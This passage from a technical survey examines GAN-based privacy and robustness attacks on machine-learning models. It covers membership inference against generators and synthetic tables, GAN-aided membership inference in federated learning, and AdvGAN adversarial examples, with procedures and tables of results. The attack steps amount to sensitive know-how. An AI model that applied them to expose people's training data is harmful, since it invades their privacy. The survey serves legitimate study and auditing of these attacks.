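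The test for a single record addresses a problem that affects every attack with a generator. Researchers measure success against the true images, which a real attacker doesn't have. An attacker can judge whether a reconstructed face looks plausible, though GGL's output would look plausible and still be wrong. They can't judge a row of numbers about someone's income and working hours in the same way. Diana and colleagues give an example from an earlier attack of the same family. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

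Their method also works only under narrow conditions. The server has to depart from the protocol and send parameters it has designed for the attack, clients have to accept them without checking, and the attacked layer has to be fully connected. Fully connected input layers are common in models for tabular data but rare in image classifiers.

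## Membership inference against generative models

Membership inference against a generative model matters most when the model stands in for data too sensitive to publish. A hospital might release synthetic scans, or the generator that makes them, in place of its patients' scans, and a successful attack would reveal whose scans the generator was trained on. A generator only produces samples, rather than reporting a confidence for any input as a classifier does, so the attacker has to find another way to compute a membership score.

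### Why a discriminator gives members away

A GAN's discriminator scores records, and during training it sees each real record hundreds of times with the label "real". In a training set of n photographs, each one makes up 1/n of the real data, and the generator will almost never reproduce it pixel for pixel, so the best possible discriminator would give it a score close to 1. It would give a similar photograph from outside the set a score of 0. Actual networks don't separate the two so sharply, but long training on few records pushes them in that direction.

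*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presents two attacks that exploit this gap. Both assume the attacker has a pool of suspected records and knows the size of the training set, n. In the white-box attack, the attacker has the target's discriminator and doesn't train a model. The attacker runs every suspected record through the discriminator, sorts the records by score and names the top n as members.

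In the black-box attack, the attacker can only collect samples from the target.

1. The attacker trains a local GAN, using the target's samples as its "real" data.
2. The attacker discards the local generator and keeps the local discriminator.
3. The attacker ranks the suspected records with that discriminator and names the top n.

The local discriminator has no access to the target's training data, so it can learn about that data only from the target's output. If the target tends to produce near-copies of its training records, the local discriminator learns to give high scores to images that resemble those records. The attacker needs only samples from the target, so the target can be any generative model.

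### What LOGAN achieved

Hayes and colleagues tested the attacks on 13,233 face photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, and 88,702 retinal scans from a dataset on diabetic eye disease. For LFW and CIFAR-10, they usually trained the target model on a random 10% of the images, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For the best attack of each kind, the table shows the share of records identified as members that were in the training data.

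| Dataset | Guessing | White-box | Black-box | Black-box, some memberships known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 10% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 37% | 58% |
| Retinal scans | 20% | 95% | 22% | 81% |

The last column shows results for an unusually well-informed attacker, who already knows which records are members for up to 30% of the members and which are not for up to 30% of the non-members. For the retinal scans, 30% of the members is more than 5,000 training images.

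The retinal test also has a design flaw. The target trained on the scans that showed moderate to severe disease, which made up 19.7% of the dataset, and the remaining scans were the non-members. A discriminator could therefore separate the two groups by recognising diseased eyes, without having memorised any scans. An attacker who holds a scan could see the disease in it anyway. One version of the LFW test has a similar problem, because its members were all the photographs of the ten most photographed people. The black-box attack reached 63% on that version, against a base rate of 12%, but it may have recognised the people rather than the particular photographs. The tests that used random 10% splits are better evidence.

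White-box access didn't always give the attacker a near-perfect score. BEGAN is a GAN whose discriminator tries to reconstruct images instead of labelling them real or fake. When the target was a BEGAN trained on CIFAR-10, only 19% of the records the attack identified as members were correct, compared with 62% on LFW. The length of training mattered too. On CIFAR-10, a target that combined a GAN with another generative model leaked little for about 250 passes over the data, but the attack's score then climbed to 80% by pass 400.

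Hayes and colleagues also tried a simple attack with no discriminator. They measured the distance from each suspected record to every generated sample, averaged the distances and guessed that the records with the smallest averages were training data. The attack did no better than chance. One near-copy of a training image hardly moves an average over thousands of samples, so the measure mostly reflects how typical an image is.

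### Reading a 37% success rate

*LOGAN* reports precision but calls it accuracy. Its figures also equal the true-positive rate, because the attacker labels exactly as many records as members as there are actual members.

In the CIFAR-10 test, 6,000 of the 60,000 images were members. The black-box attacker flagged 6,000 images as members and was right about 37% of them, or 2,220. The other 3,780 were among the 54,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 7%. Members were therefore about five times as likely as non-members to be flagged. This is a real leak, but it would be weak evidence about any one person, since most of the flagged images were non-members.

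The attack was right in 87% of all 60,000 verdicts. This figure is much higher than 37%, but still below the 90% an attacker would get by answering "non-member" every time. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) report the same effect in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, where they tried LOGAN's white-box attack on MuseGAN, which composes music for several instruments. They trained one model on a tenth of the music and for ten times as many rounds as usual, so that it would overfit. The attack's accuracy was 82%, but it found only about 11% of the members, which is what guessing would find, so even a discriminator trained to overfit can fail to reveal its training data. On a second model, trained on half of the music, the attack was right about half the time.

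*Mace* (Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for how the attacker's verdict should depend on how rare members are. If a score is three times as common among members as among non-members, the best verdict is "member" when half the candidates are members, but "non-member" when only one in ten is. Xu and colleagues use this formula to estimate the most that any attacker could learn from a given score, which is more useful to a publisher than the result of one particular attack. They regard the discriminator's output as the most revealing score known for GANs, and protections such as privGAN therefore split the data among several discriminators.

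### Counting near-copies

Developers normally discard the discriminator after training, so attacks that use only the generator's output are the more common threat. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, fixed the weakness of the average-distance attack by ignoring every generated sample that isn't close to the record. Their Monte Carlo attack draws n samples g_1 to g_n from the target and gives a record x the score

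f(x) = (1/n) Σ 1[d(g_i, x) ≤ ε]

The bracket equals 1 if sample g_i lies within distance ε of x and 0 otherwise, so f(x) is the share of samples within ε of x. To set ε, the attacker finds the distance from each suspected record to its nearest sample and takes the median, so that half the records have at least one sample within ε.

The results depend heavily on the choice of distance d. The best results came from principal component analysis, which compresses each image to a few dozen numbers that capture most of the variation between images. Comparing the images' colours alone did no better than chance.

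Hilprecht and colleagues measured attack success in two ways, and in both, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In single membership inference, the attacker gets 100 members and 100 non-members mixed together and names the 100 records with the highest scores as members. In set membership inference, the attacker gets the same records already sorted into two groups and says which group came from the training set. The second test suits a regulator who suspects a company of using a whole database without permission.

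Against a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the Monte Carlo attack scored 51% on single records and 65% on sets, while LOGAN's discriminator attack scored 98% on single records. On MNIST, the discriminator attack did no better than chance, while the Monte Carlo attack identified the right set about 75% of the time. The Monte Carlo attack needs a generator good enough to produce near-copies of training records, and Hilprecht and colleagues attribute its poor CIFAR-10 result to blurry samples.

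The attack's slight edge on individual records can explain the set result, which is therefore not evidence of a second, larger leak. On CIFAR-10, an average of 51.3 of the 100 records the attack named as members were members. If the records behave independently, that number has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so members would be in the majority about 64% of the time, close to the 65% observed. With 1,000 records in each group, the same edge would identify the right set about 87% of the time. A regulator with a large database can therefore detect a leak that gives an attacker almost no information about any one person.

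The result can count as proof only if the two groups are alike except in membership. If the suspected database contains studio portraits and the comparison group contains holiday snapshots, a model trained on other people's studio portraits will seem to have used the database. The regulator also has to repeat the comparison on many subsets. Chow and colleagues recorded 100% set accuracy on MuseGAN at every stage of training, but each figure came from a single comparison, which can only give 0% or 100%. On single records, the attack's accuracy stayed at about 50%. Chow and colleagues suspect that their distance, calculated on raw musical notation, didn't capture what makes two pieces similar.

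### Calibrated reconstruction

*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by what the attacker can access. The attacker may have only a batch of generated samples, may also be able to choose the generator's input noise, may have the generator's parameters, or may have the discriminator as well. The paper's own attack covers the first three cases and relies on the idea that a generator should be able to reproduce its training records more closely than other records.

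An attacker who has only generated samples finds the one nearest to the record x and uses the distance between them as the reconstruction error. An attacker who can choose the noise searches for the input z that brings the output G(z) closest to x. An attacker who has the model's parameters can run the same search using gradients, which is faster and usually gets closer. A small error suggests that x is a member of the training set.

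Some images, however, are easy for any generator. A face against a plain background will have a small error whether or not it was in the training set, and a face with an elaborate hat will have a large one. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference GAN, trained on related data that doesn't overlap with the target's:

L_cal(x) = L(x, target) − L(x, reference)

L is the reconstruction error. Suppose the plain face has an error of 0.10 on the target model and 0.09 on the reference model, while the face with the hat has errors of 0.30 and 0.38. The plain face has the lower raw error, which suggests that it is the member. Subtracting the reference error corrects for how hard each face is to reproduce. This gives calibrated errors of +0.01 for the plain face and −0.08 for the face with the hat, which suggests that the face with the hat is the member instead.

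The target in the comparison below is PGGAN, a strong image generator of the time, trained on 20,000 celebrity portraits. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the attacker has | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Monte Carlo | 0.52 |
| Samples | GAN-Leaks, calibrated | 0.54 |
| Samples | LOGAN with a local GAN | 0.56 |
| Choice of noise | GAN-Leaks, calibrated | 0.58 |
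| Generator's parameters | GAN-Leaks, calibrated | 0.68 |
| Discriminator | LOGAN | 0.91 |

Even these scores are slightly inflated, because Chen and colleagues put all of a person's photographs on the same side of the split. When they split the photographs at random, the score of the uncalibrated attack that used the generator's parameters fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

The size of the training set made more difference than the choice of attack. Using only generated samples and no calibration, the attack on PGGAN had an AUC of 1.00 when the target trained on 64 portraits, 0.95 for 1,024, 0.79 for 2,048, 0.58 for 4,096 and 0.51 for 20,000. Chen and colleagues warn that medical datasets are often small enough to be vulnerable. A small training set probably also helped LOGAN, whose LFW target trained on only 1,323 faces.

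### What the attacker's GAN adds

In LOGAN's black-box attack, the local GAN learns a measure of similarity, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a distance. On the celebrity portraits, this gave an AUC 0.02 to 0.04 higher than attacks that compare samples directly. On patient records from an intensive-care database, it gave little or no advantage. Against one medical generator trained on 64 patients, LOGAN's local GAN scored 0.45, worse than guessing, while calibrated GAN-Leaks scored 0.91. With 8,192 patients, both scored 0.51. Against a second generator, the two attacks scored within 0.03 of each other at every training-set size.

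The local GAN is also more expensive. Hayes and colleagues needed 50,000 training steps with 32 samples each, or 1.6 million samples. These would have cost about $2,400 at the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google then charged for a comparable service. Training took 42 minutes. A Monte Carlo attack on MNIST used a million samples and took about seven minutes on a rented machine, for roughly ten cents of computing.

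Calibrating GAN-Leaks requires a reference model, which is a GAN of the attacker's own, so only the uncalibrated form works without one. On PGGAN, calibration raised the AUC only from 0.53 to 0.54 for an attacker with samples alone, but from 0.59 to 0.68 for an attacker with the generator's parameters. In these tests, a GAN was more useful for measuring how hard a record is to reproduce than for detecting members.

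### Private GANs and diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of image generation. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) compared how vulnerable the two are to membership inference on MNIST, with and without differentially private training. For each setting, they trained 20 shadow models on separate data to learn how members' scores differ from those of non-members. The score was the discriminator's output for GANs and the error in removing noise from an image for diffusion models.

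Without privacy protection, the GAN and the diffusion model had nearly the same AUC, at 0.74 and 0.75 respectively. A gap appeared once training was private. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality in which lower is better. The GAN in the table is the better of two versions, the one that adjusts how often the discriminator trains.

| Privacy budget ε | GAN, AUC | Diffusion, AUC | GAN, FID | Diffusion, FID |
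|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

Worse images don't fully explain the GAN's lower leakage, because at ε = 1 the two models' images were equally poor. Sebag and colleagues attribute the gap to how diffusion models train. The loss gives great weight to images with very little noise, by a factor of

λ(σ) = (σ² + s²) / (σs)²

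where σ is the amount of noise and s is the spread of the data. With s = 0.5, the weight is 8 at σ = 0.5 and 404 at σ = 0.05. A slight change in the model's parameters therefore has a large effect on the loss, and so can the removal of one training record. A GAN's discriminator has no such weights, and its generator never touches the real data.

Their proof establishes a higher upper bound on leakage for diffusion models, which doesn't by itself mean that these models leak more. In the experiment, the researchers attacked the diffusion models with a form of LiRA, but for the GANs they trained an ordinary classifier on the discriminator's scores, so part of the gap may come from the better attack. On the other hand, the GAN attack needed the discriminator's output, which a publisher who releases only the generator would keep private.

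### Attacks on synthetic tables

Companies and public bodies increasingly share synthetic tables in place of customer or census records, and current research on membership inference studies these tables closely. The strongest attacks target one record at a time. As in LiRA, the attacker trains shadow models with and without the target record. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell from a synthetic table whether the record was in the training data, and applies it to the published table.

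In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) ran this attack with 1,200 training runs per target, against generators trained on 1,000 records each. On US census income data, the attack on CTGAN, a GAN for tables, had an AUC of 0.59 for the most unusual record and 0.54 for a typical one. The attack was much more successful against two generators that aren't GANs. Its AUC was 0.79 for the unusual record and 0.67 for the typical one against SynthPop, and above 0.8 for both against BayNet. An average over all records can therefore hide a serious risk to the few people whose records are unusual.

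This attack takes too much computation for most publishers who want to check their own data. It also needs many times more records than the generator trained on. DOMIAS, which needs less computation, compares the density of synthetic records around the target with the density of reference records there, similar to the calibration in GAN-Leaks. It scored only 0.51 on CTGAN. Distance to the closest record, the common check that needs the least computation, tests whether synthetic records lie nearer to the training data than to records held back from training. It detected a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator.

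Scassola and colleagues propose an audit in which the publisher trains the generator separately on two different sets of records and produces a synthetic table from each. A classifier learns to tell the two tables apart and then tries to sort the real records into the sets they came from. If it does better than chance, the synthetic tables carry traces of individual records. The audit found a risk in 24 of the 33 combinations and scored 0.53 on CTGAN. However, its scores barely correlated with those of the shadow-model attack on the most unusual records, so a low score doesn't mean that the people in those records are safe.

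The three researchers work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data, and included its generator in the tests. It also leaked, with an AUC of 0.63 for the most unusual record. The generators with no significant leak all produced poor data, so CTGAN's low scores alone are not a reason to prefer it.

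## Membership inference in federated learning with GAN-made data

A client in federated learning receives each new version of the global model, which helps it run membership inference on other clients' records. The target is usually a classifier rather than a generative model, and the standard attack needs a second classifier trained to recognize how models respond to their own training records. A client often has too little data to train one. Several research groups have used a GAN to generate the missing data, and some report accuracies above 90%, but the most fully described of these attacks doesn't measure membership.

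### Shadow models and the data they need

An attacker doesn't know which records are members, so can't learn from the target alone how it responds to them. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* with shadow models, imitations of the target that the attacker trains on known records.

1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and, for each shadow model, picks one set to train on and an equally large set to hold back.
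2. The attacker trains the shadow model in the same way as the target.
3. The attacker runs both sets through the shadow model and labels the outputs "in" for the training set and "out" for the other.
4. The attacker trains an attack classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs, with a separate classifier for each class of the target.
5. The attacker runs the suspected record through the target and gives the output to the attack classifier.

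Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on equal numbers of members and non-members. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers, its median precision across classes was 78% for a target trained on 2,500 images and 71% for one trained on 15,000. Because the attack found nearly every member, these precisions imply that it also flagged about 28% and 41% of non-members. The targets overfitted badly, and even the one trained on 15,000 images classified only 60% of new images correctly.

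Shokri and colleagues also had a method for attackers without data similar to the target's training data. The attacker starts with a random record, changes a few features at a time and keeps the changes that make the target more confident in a chosen class. The attacker then trains the shadow models on the records this produces. Against a model of shopping habits built on Google's platform, the attack was 90% accurate with these synthetic records and 94% with real ones. The researchers warned that the search may fail on high-resolution images because there are too many possible images to explore this way.

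A malicious client has white-box access to the model and knows that its own training records are members. If it keeps a few records out of training, it also has known non-members. But it has known members and non-members only for the classes it holds. A client with only 5s and 6s has no examples of how the model treats 3s, and a classifier's outputs differ so much between classes that Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack classifier for each class.

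### What the generator supplies

In *GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* (2020), Jingwen Zhang and others proposed that the client generate the missing data with a GAN. In the general design that Bai, Hu and colleagues describe in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), the client uses the global model as the discriminator, as in the attack by Hitaj and colleagues, and updates it as training continues. Once the generator has produced enough samples, the client uses them for shadow training. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) presents feature inference as a way to strengthen membership inference when data are scarce.

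The generator's samples are not members, since no honest client trained on them. To get "in" and "out" examples, the attacker must train a shadow model on some of the samples and hold back the rest. The attack classifier will work on real images only if the samples vary as real images do. If the generator makes thousands of nearly identical 3s, the shadow model will do as well on the held-out 3s as on those it trained on, and the attack classifier will have no difference to learn.

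The generated samples also lack class labels, so the client usually labels them with the global model's prediction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *ALGANs* that this is imprecise when the prediction is ambiguous. For example, a sample that the model scores as 48% a 4 and 46% a 9 would get the label 4. They instead use active learning, in which an algorithm selects the samples whose labels would be most informative and obtains labels for those. This can correct a generated image's class, but it gives the attacker no new information about which real images trained the model.

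### A procedure that predicts the class

In *Beyond Model-Level Membership Privacy Leakage* (2020), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind GAN-Leaks, tried to determine whether a record belongs to one chosen participant. Their experiments had five participants, including an attacker who only observes the global model. Each participant declares its labels before training, and the method assumes that no two participants hold the same label. For example, one might declare 0, 1 and 5, and another 2 and 7.

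1. The participants train normally until the global model is 93% accurate.
2. In each later round, the attacker copies the new global model into the discriminator and trains a generator to make images of a chosen class.
3. The attacker does this for all ten classes and labels each image with the global model's prediction.
4. The attacker trains a new classifier on the generated images to recognise the ten classes.
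5. The attacker runs a target set through this classifier. The set contains training images from the victim and from other participants.
6. If the predicted class is one that the victim declared, the attacker marks the image "in". Otherwise the attacker marks it "out".

Generated digits had recognisable outlines after 100 rounds and clearer ones after 400. The attack worked well on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the victim held one or two classes, but less well when it held three or five.

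Chen and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the number of images the attacker marks "in" by the number of the victim's images in the target set. Taken literally, this formula counts other participants' images as successes if the attacker marks them "in", so the result could exceed 100%. If the count includes only the victim's images, the result is a true-positive rate, and an attacker who marked everything "in" would score 100%.

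### Class ownership is not membership

The attack uses no shadow models, and its classifier learns to distinguish digits, such as a 3 from a 7, rather than members from non-members. Testing on the target set can't reveal this problem because every image in it was used to train the global model, so the set contains no true non-members.

Suppose the victim declared the label 3 and trained on 1,000 images of 3s. Add 1,000 other images of 3s that no participant trained on, and suppose the attacker's classifier recognises 95% of all 3s.

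| Images of 3s | Marked "in" | Marked "out" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 the victim trained on | 950 | 50 |
| 1,000 nobody trained on | 950 | 50 |

The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate are both 95%. The attacker is right about 950 members and 50 non-members, or 1,000 images out of 2,000, the same as a coin toss. The same attack would score 95% on the measure that Chen and colleagues use. When the two rates are equal, they cancel out of the formula for precision, so precision equals π, the share of members among the candidates. The attacker therefore learns nothing new about membership from a verdict of "in".

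The attacker has learned that the image shows a 3, which anyone can see, and that the victim holds 3s, which the victim declared. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) counts as leakage only what an attacker can learn about the training data from the model but not from models trained on other data from the same distribution. A model trained on entirely different 3s would lead the attacker to the same verdicts, so this definition excludes them.

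The attacker doesn't need the GAN even to recognise the class, and would probably have done better using the global model directly. The attacker already has that model, which correctly classified 99.45% of MNIST test images and 93.71% of CIFAR-10 test images. Chen and colleagues report a result close to 76% on CIFAR-10 for a victim with one class.

A model may recognise its training images slightly more often than new ones, which would be evidence of membership, but the gap has to be small here. Even if the global model classified every training image correctly, an attacker who marked every correctly classified image "in" would do little better than chance on a balanced test. On MNIST, the attacker would find all the members but also flag 99.45% of the non-members, for an accuracy of 50.3%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy would be 53.1%. An attacker could learn more from other signs, such as the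 model's confidence, but this procedure doesn't use them.

The drop in performance with more classes doesn't follow from the rule itself. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes. If the victim holds one class, the attacker correctly marks 90% of the victim's images "in" and wrongly marks 1.1% of everyone else's. With five classes, the figures are 94.4% and 5.6%, so the gap is the same. One possible cause of the drop is overlap, because five participants can't each hold three of ten classes without sharing some, and the rule can't distinguish between two owners of the same class.

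If an attacker already knows that an image was in the training set, and only one participant holds that class, the image must be that participant's. Bai and colleagues distinguish record-level attacks, which test whether a record was in the combined training data, from source-level attacks, which also identify the client it came from. By their definition, a source-level attack must return "none" for a record that no client trained on. The rule used by Chen and colleagues can't do this for a class the victim holds.

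### Checking the other GAN attacks

A sound test of membership inference compares members with non-members of the same class, drawn at random from the same source. Testing whether an attack can identify which client owns a record also requires training images of that class from other clients. When clients share classes, the attacker has to find some other difference between them. Bai and colleagues describe an attack by Hu and others in which the server calculates a record's loss on each client's model and picks the client with the lowest loss.

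The abstract of *GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* reports 98% accuracy but doesn't describe the non-members. Bai and colleagues classify the attack as source-level, like Chen and colleagues' attack, and list random guessing as its only comparison. The 98% would be impressive if the non-members came from the same classes as the members, but an ordinary image classifier could match it if they came from different classes.

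Xie and colleagues attribute the attack's high accuracy to active learning. But better class labels would also help an attack that only recognises classes, so a gain from them wouldn't by itself show that the attack detects members.

In *Membership inference attack and defense method in federated learning based on GAN*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) present a class-level attack on the training data of all participants and a user-level attack on that of a chosen participant. Both were over 90% accurate. When they added specially designed noise to the global model's parameters, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they equate with random guessing. That figure suggests they tested equal numbers of members and non-members, but the members could still have been the victim's 3s and the non-members other people's 7s, so that recognising the digit was enough. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence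 that the attacks relied on more than class recognition, because the defence is meant to keep the global model accurate, and an accurate model still recognises 3s. However, the noise may simply have stopped the generator from working.

Sui, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level membership inference attacks in federated Learning based on active GAN*, first infer whether a record is a member and then which participant it belongs to, which is the right order. They report good results on five datasets. Their first step needs the same-class comparison, because an error there carries over to the second.

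Some surveys still treat realistic samples as evidence of membership. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a generator to imitate clients' data and can then determine whether a particular record was in the training set, but it does not explain how the imitations reveal this. A generator that has learned what the digit 3 looks like will make convincing 3s whether or not a particular image was in the training data.

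### Attacks without a GAN

Nasr and colleagues showed that a client can infer membership without generating any images. For each suspected record, the attacker calculates the gradient of the global model's loss. Training pushes this gradient towards zero for members, so it tends to be larger for non-members. The attacker collects gradients, losses and outputs from several versions of the global model and feeds them to an attack classifier.

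An active attacker also interferes with training. Before uploading its parameters W, the client changes them to raise the loss L_x on a suspected record x:

W ← W + γ · ∂L_x/∂W

Here γ sets the size of the change. If another client has x, its next round of training sharply reduces the loss again. Otherwise, nothing in training directly corrects the change.

Nasr and colleagues gave each of four participants a random sample of the data, so a record's class revealed almost nothing about whether it was a member. Guessing would be right 50% of the time because they tested equal numbers of members and non-members. The active server in the table also isolates its victim by withholding the other participants' updates.

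| Data and model | Client, passive | Client, active | Server, passive | Server, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| Texas hospital stays | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 82.5% |

These results are lower than those of the GAN papers, but they are much better evidence of membership leakage. They still depend on a well-informed attacker, whose classifier was trained on 15,000 known members in the CIFAR-100 tests. In a separate comparison on AlexNet, a passive client's accuracy also fell as participants were added, from 89.0% with two to 67.2% with five.

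*GBMIA* does not use an attack classifier, so it needs no data to train one. The attacker raises the model's loss on the suspected record, then checks whether the model classifies the record correctly and how large the gradient is for that record. Either a client or the server can run the attack.

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a server can also replace shadow models with the updates it receives from other clients. If the clients' datasets don't overlap, most clients can't have trained on a given record, so their updates show what an update looks like when that record isn't in the training data.

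1. For each client, the server measures how closely the client's update aligns with the gradient for the suspected record.
2. It fits a bell curve to the scores of the clients other than the victim, after removing any that are unusually high.
3. It calculates how much of the curve lies below the victim's score.
4. It averages this figure over all rounds and answers "member" if the average exceeds a threshold.

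If the other clients' scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a victim's score of 0.04 is above about 98% of the curve. One such round could be chance, but a high average over hundreds of rounds is strong evidence.

With CIFAR-100 divided evenly among ten clients, FedMIA found 67% of members on AlexNet and 69% on ResNet18, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best older attacks found 55% and 44%. FedMIA requires access to individual clients' updates, so an ordinary client can't run it.

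Zhu and colleagues then gave clients increasingly different mixes of classes. In the most uneven setting, FedMIA found 98% of members on AlexNet, while the share found by an older attack that follows a record across rounds rose from 25% to 96%. They point out that if a client holds only one class, guessing membership from a record's label is already a strong baseline. Their results on evenly divided data are therefore better evidence that the attack detects individual records.

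Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, reduced the computation needed for shadow models in centralised training. Their attacker can only query the target and trains ten models to reproduce its outputs, while the strongest competing attack needs 256 shadow models. Further training on selected records then shows how such a model responds to members. The attack took 0.64 hours on MNIST, compared with 14.31 hours for the competing attack. It requires data from the same distribution as the target's training data, which a federated client may lack.

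| Dataset | Accuracy on a balanced test | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.1% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.5% | 7.3% |

Du and colleagues' attack outperformed twelve others, but on MNIST it was only four points better than guessing. A federated client might do better because it sees the model's parameters and many versions of the model. But a good digit classifier behaves almost the same on new digits as on those it trained on, so an accuracy above 90% on MNIST is more likely to come from comparing different digits than from detecting members.

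## Adversarial examples made by generators

The best-known methods of making adversarial examples compute a separate change for each input and need no generator. With a GAN, the attacker does most of the computation beforehand by training a generator, which can then alter any new image in a single pass. Another kind of attack searches a generator's possible outputs for a realistic image that the target model misclassifies.

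### Computing a separate change for each input

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient of the model's loss, taken with respect to the pixels:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f(x), y))

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L is the loss and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Every pixel changes by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.03, a pixel with value 0.40 drops to 0.37 if its gradient is negative and rises to 0.43 if its gradient is positive, however small the gradient is.

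Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. It recalculates the gradient after each step and clips the total change to the ε limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. In simplified form, it minimises

‖η‖ + λ·ℓ(x + η, t)

where η is the change, t is the label the attacker wants, ℓ is low when the model gives that label, and λ sets how much success counts against size.

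All three attacks need gradients from the target, or from a substitute, for every new input. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how long it took to make 1,000 adversarial examples. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and a Carlini–Wagner-type optimisation attack took more than three hours. Their trained generator, AdvGAN, took less than 0.01 seconds.

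### How AdvGAN works

AdvGAN's generator takes a real image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the attacker adds to x. The discriminator D tries to tell altered images from real ones, and the target f classifies the altered image. The generator trains to minimise

L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

L_adv is high until f gives the label the attacker wants. L_GAN is high when D recognises the image as altered. L_hinge equals max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), so it is zero unless the perturbation's ℓ2 norm exceeds a chosen limit c. α and β weight the last two terms.

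Suppose x is a handwritten 3 and the attacker wants f to classify it as an 8. At first, f's raw scores for the altered image are 4.0 for 3 and 2.5 for 8, with every other digit lower. L_adv is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, or zero if the target label is ahead. D gives the image a score of 0.2, the perturbation has size 1.9, and c is 1.5. The table uses a least-squares version of the GAN loss, ½(D − 1)², and sets both weights to 1.

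| Term | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| L_adv | 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 0 (8 now leads by 0.2) |
| L_GAN | ½(0.2 − 1)² = 0.32 | ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125 |
| L_hinge | 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 | 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2 |
| Total | 2.22 | 0.325 |

Once 8 has the highest score, further training on this image only makes the perturbation smaller and harder for D to recognise. If both weights were 0.01, the last two terms would add less than 0.01 to the early total of about 1.5, so training would improve little except success against f.

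The attacker trains the generator G on this loss, averaged over many images, and needs gradients from the target model f throughout training. After that, G can alter new images without any access to f. Xiao and colleagues call this a semi-white-box attack. It suits an attacker who temporarily had a copy of the model, although the attacker may need a new generator if the target is retrained. Attackers can train similar generators to make backdoor triggers.

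An attacker who can only query the target starts with a copy of it.

1. The attacker queries the target with images of their own and trains the copy to give the same probabilities.
2. The attacker trains G and D against the copy.
3. The attacker queries the target with the altered images and trains the copy on those answers too.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3.

Xiao and colleagues compared this with stopping after step 2. The table shows success rates for three MNIST classifiers and two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

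| Target | Copy trained once | Copy updated during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The updates help so much because a copy can match the target on ordinary images and still respond differently to altered ones. Model C is the exception because its copy had the same architecture. An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly may therefore need far fewer queries.

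### Defended models and the MNIST challenge

When AdvGAN had access to an ordinary classifier during training, its attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time in one MNIST test and 99.3% of the time against the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on MNIST, enough to turn black into dark grey, and by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN against models defended by three forms of adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples. AdvGAN had a higher success rate than FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it fooled the defended models only 5.6% to 29.5% of the time. Two of the three defences used examples made with FGSM, a single-step attack that is much weaker than PGD. AdvGAN's advantage over other attacks on these models is therefore weak evidence that it can overcome a good defence.

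The researchers also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence, so they trained the generator on an undefended version of each model. This understates what an informed attacker could do. However, on CIFAR-10, all three attacks did best against the model trained with the strongest defence. One possible reason is that this model makes more mistakes on images of every kind, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary errors.

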